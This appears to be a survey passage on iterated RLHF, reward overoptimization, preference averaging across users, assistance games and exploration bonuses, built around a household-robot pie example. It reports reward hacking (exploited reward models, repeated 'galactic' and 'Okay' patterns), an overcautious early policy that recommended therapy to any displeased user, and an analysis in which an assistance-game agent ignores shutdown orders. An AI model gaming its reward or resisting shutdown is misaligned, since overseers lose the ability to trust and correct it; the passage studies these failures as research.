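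- Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no substitute for pooling the data, although it came closer with larger reward models.
- Restarting the policy from the starting model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

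Dong and colleagues saw no such harm when they continued training from the latest policy, but they used a different algorithm and much larger models. Continuing is risky when an early reward model is poor.

Overoptimization also affects larger, more recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

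The researchers then tried something close to an extra round. They built about 15,000 pairs in which one response showed an exploit they had found and the other showed none, added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, and retrained the reward model. With the retrained model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.5 per cent before retraining to 78.6 per cent after, so that test did not reveal which behaviours a policy could exploit.

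This is evidence against expecting one more round to fix the problem, but it does not test human feedback, because no person judged the new pairs. The preferred response had to rank in the top quarter by the original reward model's score, which could have carried over some of the old errors. To address the problem, the researchers corrected the training signal more often. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of responses and could write a penalty for an overused pattern. With this method, the MindEval score averaged 3.84 late in training, though the method can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared.

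Frequent updates of the reward model do not guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online RLHF algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. One possible cause is a reward model too simple to represent what people want. Suppose it can detect that responses B and C both cite a source but cannot detect that C's source is invented. It will then give both responses the same score however many labels it is trained on, so lowering C's score also lowers B's.

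Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study how such errors can reinforce themselves. Ordinary RLHF treats the reward model as fixed while training the policy, even though the policy's responses will become the reward model's next training data. The researchers derive the missing term, which measures how a response would change the reward model. In the A, B, C example, a policy trained with this term would avoid C, because labels for C would lower its score. Without the term, the policy can keep producing overrated responses, and in some settings retraining on them reinforces the errors. The researchers call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the result.

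The exact term takes too much compute to calculate for a language model, so the researchers instead penalize responses whose scores fell when the reward model was last updated. On 817 questions, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that consulted the simulated rater directly won 440 and lost 256. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, so this test may exaggerate the problem for developers who retrain the whole network.

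### Loss of variety

A policy can also become too narrow when the labels are accurate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated rounds of IPO. In each round, a response's new probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β)

where π₀ is the reference policy and w(y) is the average chance that people prefer y to a response from the comparison data. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 60 per cent of the time, and β = 0.1. The difference in w is then always 0.1, so the exponential factor favours the first response by e¹, or 2.7 to 1. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and never changes, the trained policy gives the first response 73 per cent of the time, however many rounds there are. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the factors multiply, as they do in iterative DPO. After five rounds,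 the policy gives the first response more than 99 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of people's choices still favour the second.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking and the latest policy always becomes the reference, the policy converges to giving only the top-ranked response. If the reference only partly follows the policy, the policy doesn't collapse completely, but it can come very close. They obtain similar results for DPO.

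If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, a fixed uniform reference and comparisons only between the current policy's responses, the condition for persistent oscillation holds. If half the comparison data instead comes from a fixed source, the policy provably converges. Older data is therefore useful even though it no longer matches the policy.

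To see whether this happens with realistic preferences, the researchers ran the equations on preference tables derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. As the updates became more aggressive or the reference followed the policy more closely, policies oscillated more on the 118 tables with cycles and became more extreme on the 4,924 tables with consistent rankings. The researchers calculated these results with four responses per prompt and did not train a language model. They also chose at random which quality to compare for each pair of responses, so some of the cycles may be artificial.

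A loss of variety makes later comparisons less informative, and it can also stop the policy from producing responses that many people want. If the 60–40 split reflects two groups with different tastes, the larger group gets its preferred response almost every time and the smaller group almost never does.

### When the raters are wrong

In the A, B, C example, the second round worked because the raters recognised that C was bad. If they instead don't check the citation and value C at 3, C beats B 73 per cent of the time, and retraining the reward model lowers C's score only from 4 to 3. The new policy then gives C about ten times as often as the starting model did. More labels make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the truth. The standard error of C's estimated one-point lead over B is about 0.23 after 100 comparisons between them and about 0.02 after 10,000.

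This example is close to what happened in practice. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Training on such choices can lead a policy to produce more links, whether or not they work, and the next round can reinforce this behavior. Flattery can become more common in the same way if raters like it.

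A reward model's mistake can look the same whether it comes from rater error or missing data. In one test by Bai and colleagues, a person asks how a US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and gives a fluent explanation with false numbers. The reward model strongly preferred the false answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this example may have misled the model because a person wrote both answers, whereas all its training data came from models. If so, labels for similar answers could fix the problem. But if crowdworkers reward fluent falsehoods, those labels would make the problem worse. Developers can find out which is the case by having someone check the facts, but not by collecting another round of ordinary ratings.

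*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's state changes during annotation and systematically distorts the labels. If many raters change in the same direction, averaging their labels will not remove the distortion.

Even accurate ratings only cover the question raters were asked. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses, and trained the model to avoid it. Some early policies then recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers considered collecting more of the same data, but recognised that these comparisons taught the model what to avoid without showing it a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. They partly fixed the behaviour by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

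### Correction between versions

Repeated rounds of preference learning recover part of the most basic benefit claimed for assistance, which is that a system's actions can produce evidence that changes what it does next. In an assistance game, this evidence changes the assistant's belief about the reward parameters θ, while in iterated preference learning it changes the developers' estimate of what people want, which they store in a reward model or in the policy itself.

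The correction happens between versions of the model. A user who receives C in the first round may object at once, but any benefit goes to whoever uses the next version, as with the crowdworkers in the weekly rounds. An optimal assistant would take into account that its estimate of C might be wrong, whereas standard RLHF trains the first policy as though the score of 4 were correct.

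## Uncertainty about the user within a single episode

A developer who trains an assistant is uncertain both about what people generally want from a response and about what one particular person wants now. More rounds of comparisons can reduce the first uncertainty. In the A, B, C example, another round was enough to correct C's score because C cited an invented source and was worse for every user. More rounds may not reduce the second uncertainty at all. From thousands of other people's comparisons, the developer can learn how many of them like each kind of pie but still not know which pie Alice wants tonight.

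### How one reward model averages over different people

A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so anything else that influenced the annotator's choice is missing from its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information "hidden context". It includes who the annotator is, which criterion they applied and any random errors in their judgment.

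Suppose half of annotators want apple pie, 30 per cent want blueberry and 20 per cent want cherry. An annotator choosing between two unwanted pies picks one at random. Apple then beats blueberry in 60 per cent of comparisons, with 50 points coming from people who want apple and 10 from people who want cherry. Apple beats cherry 65 per cent of the time, and blueberry beats cherry 55 per cent of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these results puts apple about 0.4 points ahead of blueberry and 0.6 ahead of cherry. These scores describe someone who mildly prefers apple, but every annotator strongly prefers one pie and is indifferent between the other two. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimates of these scores more precise.

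If opposing groups are equally large, their preferences can cancel out completely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model scores the two styles about equally, which satisfies neither user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, this averaging leads the reward model to rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to another response. It depends on how often people prefer a response, but not on how strongly.

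Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while the other users would rather read something else. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the 20 per cent of users with low incomes and −1 for everyone else. Including it is then worth 1.2 per user on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model scores that answer 1.4 points higher.

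Averaging can be harmless when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, because the learned ranking then usually matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison does not record how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) therefore also measures how long an annotator takes to choose. In its psychological model, people gather noisy evidence about two options until they reach a decision, and a strong preference usually leads to a faster choice. The paper assumes that each annotator appears only once, so it estimates the population's average preference and not any individual's.

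The correct average would still be wrong for half of the people who want pie. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that the disagreement stays visible. More data does not shrink this distribution to a single value, because it represents differences between contexts, not a shortage of data.

They tested the method on the dataset from Bai and colleagues, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the mixture. This drop showed that the data contained hidden context. The researchers also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving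 harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. Using a pessimistic estimate from the predicted distribution reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

Pessimism does not help with the pies, because each one is wrong for at least half of the population. The predicted spread could show that people disagree and that a question might be useful. However, the method models each response's distribution separately. It can represent that half of people want apple and 30 per cent want blueberry, but not that these are different people. If Alice rejects apple, the probability that she wants blueberry should rise from 30 to 60 per cent, but the method cannot make that update.

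### What a question is worth

Suppose Alice values the right pie at 10 and a wrong one at 0. Asking her a question subtracts 1 from the total, and starting the crust only after she gets home subtracts 3 because dinner will be late. The robot knows how popular each filling is but nothing about Alice's taste.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bake an apple pie without asking | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
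| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 10 − 1 − 3 | 6 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, then add the filling | 10 − 1 | 9 |

A policy that never asks the user which pie they want can learn from rounds of feedback to bake apple, the best guess. It then earns 5, and further rounds don't change that. Preserving the variety of its responses would make it do worse. A policy that bakes the three pies in proportion to their popularity earns only 3.8, because its choice doesn't depend on who will eat the pie.

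Alice's answer raises the expected value of the pie from 5 points to 10, so the value of information is 5 points, while asking her subtracts 1 point. Asking gains 4 points over guessing if the robot makes the crust first, but only 1 point if it waits to start.

These figures depend on how much users' preferences differ. If 95 per cent of users wanted apple, guessing would earn 9.5 and the best policy that asks a question would still earn 9. Rounds of ordinary feedback would then be enough, because the robot would learn from them that nearly all users want apple.

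### Alternating between learning and acting

Shah said on TalkRL that he and his coauthors included interactive reward learning in their 2020 paper mainly because people often suggested it as an alternative to assistance. His example alternates ten steps of learning with ten steps of acting.

Suppose Alice is at the office during the first learning phase. The robot can't ask her anything, so its belief stays at 50 per cent apple, 30 per cent blueberry and 20 per cent cherry. The acting module then compares the finished pies, which have expected values of 5, 3 and 2. If ten steps are enough, it makes the crust, adds apples and bakes the pie. Alice is home for the next learning phase and says she wanted blueberry, which corrects the robot's belief after the pie is finished. This design earns an average reward of 5, or 4 if the learning module asks its question when the answer can no longer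 change the pie, because asking reduces the reward by 1.

Shah's argument against separate modules has four premises:

1. The best plan combines acting with learning.
2. To choose this plan for its advantages, a planner must predict that an answer will come and that later actions can depend on it.
3. The acting module maximizes expected reward under its current belief and does not predict how that belief will change.
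4. Alternating the modules updates the belief more often, but does not change how the acting module plans.

The acting module therefore cannot choose the best plan for the right reason, although it may take the same steps by luck.

The claim that the best plan combines acting with learning depends on the task. It fails if Alice is available at the start, or if the three pies share no steps and so leave no useful work to do before she answers. The acting module's lack of foresight, by contrast, is part of the definition of reward learning. A designer could solve this problem by giving the module a forecast of the next learning phase and letting it plan around the possible answers, but the resulting planner would be doing what Shah calls assistance.

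Alternation can still work if the timing happens to be right. If the crust takes at least ten steps and Alice is home for the next learning phase, the robot asks her before adding any filling and earns 9. If the crust takes eight steps, the acting module uses the other two to prepare apples. It may also prepare the apples before the crust, since it assigns no value to leaving the choice of filling open.

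Shorter phases make it more likely that a learning phase happens to fall at the right time, but they do not make the robot wait for one. Suppose the robot alternates between learning and acting after every step and finishes the crust before Alice gets home. The acting module then starts on the apple filling, because it chooses actions as if no further information were coming, which gives pausing no value. A designer could add a rule to stop before any step that commits the robot to one filling. This would work for pies, but the designer would have to identify such steps in advance for every task.

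Planning around future answers can also lead an assistant to ignore an order to shut off. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online post about assistance games, considers a game with 100 rounds in which the human can respond to a proposed action by telling the assistant to shut off. In a game with one round, an optimal assistant that trusts the human's judgment obeys. With 99 rounds left, it may stay on, because it could still propose another action and learn that the human wants that one. Letting the human say "wait" fixes the problem in this example, since the human can then reject one proposal without ending the game. However, the fix assumes that the human makes no mistakes. If the assistant knows that some orders to shut off are errors, it may still ignore them.

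### When earlier episodes cannot reveal the goal

An architect designs each house for different clients, so an assistant cannot learn the next design's goal from earlier projects alone. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant for tasks like this, where the goal is new each time. It suggests one action at a time, observes what the person does, and updates its belief about the person's goal and about biases that might lead them to reject good advice.

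In one experiment, an assistant advised a simulated person who was planning a day trip from 100 sights. The person's interests covered 20 topics, and about half of the simulated people refused to consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. One alternative first asked the person to compare whole trips, then planned the rest alone. Over 75 runs, the advising assistant produced significantly better trips than all the alternatives after at least 18 interactions with the person. A version that could also change the trip directly needed only 8 interactions.

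This does not show that learning during the task caused the improvement. The assistant estimated the person's goals only slightly better than the other methods did, and De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain the results. They give more weight to another advantage, that a person can ignore bad advice but not a bad change to the trip.

Their second experiment supports this explanation. A simulated person managed an inventory of three products over 50 steps, with the following average results:

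| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Person works alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant acts, returning control to the person when uncertain | 163.1 |
| Assistant watches the person for ten steps, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Assistant gives advice throughout | 185.5 |
| Automated policy that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

The method that returned control when uncertain is the closest of these to an assistance game, since it mixed learning with acting, but it did no better than watching first and acting later. The comparison slightly favours watching first, because the researchers report its result for the best of several switching times. When the person could make only a few decisions, acting on the initial belief without involving them worked best, just as guessing is best when nearly everyone wants apple.

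### When the same person comes back

Suppose Alice has pie on ten nights, always wants the same filling, and says after each meal which filling she wanted. A robot that guesses on the first night and remembers her feedback earns 5 that night and 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 95. A robot that makes the crust and asks her on the first night earns 9 that night and 90 over the other nine, for a total of 99. The gap is only 4 points, and it would be the same over a thousand nights.

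The guessing robot does not need detailed feedback. If Alice says only whether the pie was right, the robot can try apple, then blueberry, then cherry. On average, it makes 0.7 wrong pies before it finds the right one and earns 93 over the ten nights. When preferences last, learning across episodes gains nearly as much as asking would.

If a wrong pie instead scores −100, perhaps because it makes Alice ill, a guess on the first night has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. The guessing robot then earns 45 on average over ten nights, while the robot that asks still earns 99. The gap grows from 4 to 54 points entirely because of the first night, since what the robot learns from a wrong guess only helps on later nights.

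Guessing can be better than asking when mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose there is no penalty for a wrong pie, but the robot loses 1 point for replacing it. Guessing then earns 9.5 points on the first night, more than asking would.

A robot that never asks could avoid the risk of a harmful pie by baking nothing. But if it gets feedback only on the pies it bakes and considers each night separately, it will never learn Alice's taste and will earn 0 over the ten nights.

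Learning across episodes also depends on preferences staying the same. The last column of this table assumes that Alice's taste each night is a new random draw from the population's tastes.

| Policy over ten nights | Same taste, wrong pie worth 0 | Same taste, wrong pie costs 100 | New taste each night, wrong pie worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bake apple | 50 | −450 | 50 |
| Guess first, then bake what Alice last wanted | 95 | 45 | 39 |
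| Make the crust, and ask whenever her taste is unknown | 99 | 99 | 90 |

If Alice's taste changes every night, the robot that remembers her last request does worse than one that always bakes apple, because it treats a one-off preference as a lasting one. When a wrong pie is worth 0, relying on memory beats asking again only if the remembered taste is more than 90 per cent likely to be correct. This threshold rises to about 99 per cent when a wrong pie is worth −100.

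A person's preferences can also change because of the interaction. Newman (2024), in a thesis on assistive robots, notes that developers often ask people what they would prefer in an imagined situation. These answers may not match what people want while doing the task, and they miss changes that arise during it.

Even when preferences change, earlier episodes can still teach an assistant how to interpret people. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human may have a different preference in every round. The assistant sees the human's action and the resulting reward, but never the preference. Although it cannot know what the human will want next, it can learn which response suits each action. If Alice takes out a particular dish on nights when she wants cherries, a robot could learn to start on the cherries when it sees that dish.

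In the long run, the paper's algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The guarantee requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on earlier rounds, which excludes people whose tastes change in response to the assistant.

Iterated preference learning can provide similar knowledge on a larger scale. Feedback from many users can teach a model what a vague request usually means and which details tend to reveal a person's goal. That knowledge helps with a new user, even though it does not include what that particular user wants.

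### Personalization and memory

To learn Alice's taste across episodes, an assistant has to keep her feedback separate from everyone else's, but a reward model trained on pooled comparisons mixes them together. *PEBS* (2026) describes the result as a model of the average rater, who corresponds to no individual. It cites Ma and colleagues' finding that the best current reward models reach only 75.9 per cent on a benchmark of individual users' preferences.

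Personalized reward models are meant to recover these individual differences. A common design combines a representation of responses, learned from all users' feedback, with a small set of weights for each user. For pies, the shared representation would describe the fillings, and Alice's weights would record how much she likes each one. This design needs less feedback from Alice because the model does not have to learn from her how pies differ.

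*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses this design for a learner that always gives each user the response that currently seems best, without deliberate experiments. The paper shows that the learner's total loss stays bounded, however long learning continues, if users differ in ways that help the learner distinguish between preferences that call for different responses. The total loss is also bounded in the ten-night example, where the guessing robot loses an average of 5 points on the first night and nothing afterwards.

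Other methods personalize without training a new model for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons in its context. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* computes a personal reward from a user's past comparisons. Developers can train a policy against this reward or use it to pick the best of several sampled responses to the user's question. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to personalize policies for new users without records of which annotator made which choice.

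Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT can also save facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. The model's weights stay the same, but its responses can depend on what the user said the week before. Like a personalized reward model, this memory helps with lasting preferences. It does not help on the first night, and even with a saved note that Alice likes blueberry, the assistant can't be sure what she wants today. Memory alone also does not lead the assistant to make the crust while it waits for an answer.

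Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, contrasted ChatGPT with assistance games in an online discussion, arguing that a key benefit of the latter is that the system keeps updating towards the user's values "without freezing for deployment". ChatGPT's developers had collected rankings from contractors during training, and users could not give the same feedback afterwards. Freedman also noted that a deployed language model's weights are frozen, so its score on the training objective can no longer affect its behaviour.

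A model with frozen weights can still learn about a user during a conversation. The optimal policy in an assistance game can also be fixed, because its input is the history of the interaction, which grows with every step. A language model likewise takes the conversation so far as input. It could therefore suggest starting with the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and use her answer, if its training had favoured such plans over a good guess at the filling.

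## Choosing what to ask, in training and during a task

Every comparison in preference training is a question to an annotator, and the developer learns far more from some of these questions than from others. An assistant can also ask its user questions during a task. The two kinds of question differ in how they arise, who learns from the answer and when the answer can help.

| Source of the question | What determines the question | Who learns from the answer | When the answer can help |
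|---|---|---|---|
| Varied responses | Chance, through random sampling | The developer | After the next update |
| Selection of pairs | Disagreement within the reward model | The developer | After the next update |
| Exploration bonus | A training term that favours unfamiliar responses | The developer | After the next update |
| Question during a task | Whether the answer could change a coming decision | The assistant serving that person | In the same task |

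### Variety from sampling

A language model samples each token from a distribution, so it usually gives two different responses to the same prompt. Most iterated methods get all their variety from this randomness. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because these methods do nothing to encourage the policy to try something new.

Passive exploration works badly when the best response is very rare. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the better one has a reward one point higher, but the starting model gives it only once in a million samples. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and so gives it more than 99 per cent of the time. But a developer who samples two responses per round from the starting model will need about 500,000 rounds,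 on average, to see it once. Until then, both responses in every pair are the same, so the annotators' choices carry no information.

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for a long time even when there are only two responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem where, with a fixed positive probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 of a point short of the optimum. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same holds for iterative DPO and for DPO on a fixed dataset. Sampling from the current policy does not solve this problem, because the current policy doesn't give the good response either.

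### Selecting which pair to label

A developer can sample more responses than annotators will see and choose the pair whose comparison should teach the most. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a March 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, tested this on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt and 64 comparisons in each batch. They compared four algorithms:

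- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects comparisons from the latest policy and retrains both networks from their initial weights after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons.
- Online RLHF makes small updates to the reward model and the policy after every batch. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and sends a random two of them to the rater.
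- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, but sends the rater the two responses whose comparison its reward model is most uncertain about.

The researchers measured this uncertainty by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. Each head combines a part whose random weights never change with a part that learns from the comparisons, and produces its own version of the reward. Because the heads start out different, their rewards can differ for responses on which the data provides little information. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent.

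Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one response to the other, and the algorithm calculates the variance of these 100 predictions. It selects the pair with the highest variance. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence about water in food, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the lowest was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

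The variance measures how much the heads disagree, which is different from how much raters disagree with each other. If every head predicts that 50 per cent of raters will prefer the first response, the variance is zero, and another label would teach the model little. If half the heads predict 10 per cent and half predict 90 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the variance is 0.16. A single answer should then raise the weight on the half that predicted it from 50 to 90 per cent. More comparisons can remove disagreement between the heads, but not the lasting disagreement between people that Siththaranjan and colleagues try to represent.

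Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers extrapolated from curves fitted to their results and project that one million comparisons would do as well as one billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. Their training set had only 200,000 prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data as they had.

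Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, because the offline baseline also lacks fresh responses and frequent updates. To make frequent updates work, the researchers had to prevent the collapse in performance they saw in earlier online algorithms. The usual training signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning minus one half, so the signals for the two responses in a pair add up to zero. The researchers added a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each signal, so that training slightly favours the model's own responses overall. With the nudge, performance did not collapse.

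In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback rated the responses in place of people. The same model measured the final policies' win rates. It made its choices at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, exactly as the learning algorithm assumes. Real annotators disagree with each other and make systematic mistakes, so the gain with people could be smaller. The experiment also covered only single responses to single prompts, and the paper leaves conversations with several turns and agents whose actions have delayed consequences to future work.

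### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

Selecting the best pair among 16 responses does not help if good responses are rare and the 16 include none. An exploration bonus makes the policy give unfamiliar responses more often. The idea comes from optimism in the face of uncertainty, a reinforcement learning principle of acting as though uncertain options are as good as the data allow. The learner then gets either a high reward or evidence that corrects its estimate.

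Xie and colleagues apply this principle in an algorithm called XPO, which adds one term to the loss of online DPO:

α · Σ log π(yᵢ)

The sum is over responses yᵢ sampled from the starting model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimizes the loss, so this term lowers the probability of the starting model's typical responses, which leaves more probability for others. XPO also takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the starting model.

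In the one-in-a-million example, nearly all the early pairs contain the familiar response twice. The DPO loss for such a pair is the same for every policy, so nothing opposes the bonus as it lowers the familiar response's probability. Eventually the policy gives the other response, and the annotator compares it with the familiar one. The DPO loss then raises the new response's probability if it is better, or brings it back down if it is worse.

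Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially as β gets smaller. It depends instead on how well a single distribution could cover the responses of every policy under consideration. With two possible responses, an even mix of both covers all policies to within a factor of two, however rare one of them is under the starting model. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that training finds the minimum of the loss, which the bonus makes harder to find. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

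Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind some earlier bonuses does not produce optimism. Those bonuses favour reward models that make the best achievable value, after subtracting the KL penalty, high. But a reward model can raise this value by adding the same amount to every score for a prompt, which changes neither its predictions nor the resulting policy. Li and colleagues prove that such a bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Under some other penalties, it pushes the policy back towards the starting model. In practice, these methods use approximations that avoid the problem, and the term in XPO is one of many that satisfy Li and colleagues' condition for optimism.

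Their condition requires a bonus to encourage responses more strongly if past policies rarely gave them, and in practice they use the starting model to measure rarity. This takes much less computation than estimating the reward model's uncertainty, but rarity and uncertainty can differ. A response may be rare because it is nonsense, and the reward model may already give it a low score with little uncertainty.

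The measured gains were modest in ordinary preference training. Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human raters. The model trained with iterative DPO beat the starting model in 73.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 72.4 per cent for XPO and 74.3 to 75.0 per cent for three versions of the new bonus. The gains were larger on difficult mathematics, where the researchers made correct answers rare by removing every training problem that the starting model could solve in two attempts. On OlympiadBench, the model trained with DPO solved 57.8 per cent of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 64.6 to 65.8 per cent for the versions with a bonus.

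Uncertainty about a reward can also be a reason for caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives optimistic and pessimistic rewards from closely related formulas. If the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic reward is μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic one is μ − σ²/(2β). Response C from the earlier example has an invented source and a score of 4. If the variance is 3 and β is 0.5, an optimistic developer trains the policy as though C were worth 7, so the policy gives C often and annotators reveal the error. A pessimistic developer trains it as though C were worth 1, so the policy mostly avoids C and the error does little harm, but few new comparisons correct it.

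A developer can use optimism while collecting comparisons and pessimism for the model that users receive. Separating the two is harder for an assistant that learns during a task, because it experiments on the person it is helping.

### When no bonus is needed

Some theoretical results suggest that ordinary sampling is enough. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm that fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, then uses the optimal policy for that model under the usual KL penalty. They call this greedy because it treats the current estimate as correct. The policy still gives varied responses because the penalty keeps it from always choosing the highest-scoring one.

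The researchers measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the optimum over all rounds. They prove that the regret of greedy sampling grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the standard lower bound grows with the square root of that number. If the number of rounds rises from a thousand to a million, its logarithm doubles while its square root increases about 32-fold.

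The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function gives each response at most exp(1/β) times as often as the starting model does, and at least 1/exp(1/β) times as often. The policy therefore never entirely stops giving a response, and further comparisons can correct a bad estimate. The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- The task has a single turn, and the prompts come from a fixed distribution.
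- The true preferences match one of the models that the learner is considering.
- The starting model remains the reference throughout.
- The learner can find the best-fitting reward model and the exact optimal policy for it.

The bound on regret is consistent with the failures of passive exploration because it also contains the factor exp(1/β). At β = 1, the factor is 2.7. The optimal policy then gives the one-in-a-million response less than three times in a million, so never discovering it adds almost no regret. At β = 0.05, the factor is 485 million, and missing the response loses nearly a full point every time. Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm only in small simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, where greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus.

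Language models can move much further from their starting point than this. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that average probability ratios exceeded e²⁵ in Bai and colleagues' runs. With rewards between 0 and 1, a ratio that high would require β to be below 0.04, and the factor in the bound would exceed 70 billion. Greedy sampling might still work well in such cases, but the theorem would no longer show that it does. Ye and colleagues' method adds a second policy, the "enhancer", to provide responses that help the main policy learn.

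Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtains a stronger result with a less demanding measure of regret, which counts only the loss from choosing the reward model's top-ranked response. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 2, but learned rewards of 1 and 3. The policy will give the better response too often to be optimal under the KL penalty, which counts as regret in Wu and colleagues' analysis. The regret is zero under Kang's measure because the reward model still ranks the better response first.

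Kang assumes that the best response scores at least a fixed margin higher than every other response, under every reward function the learner considers. This excludes prompts with several answers that are almost equally good. Under the same assumptions, learning from a fixed dataset also works well, provided the starting model wrote the responses in it.

### Informative questions and useful questions

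All these methods are designed to learn the reward function or a policy that does well on the training prompts. A person with a decision to make needs only the information that bears on that decision. Suppose a household robot can ask Alice one question before it makes a pie. It could ask which of two colours she prefers for her house, or which of two fillings she would like.

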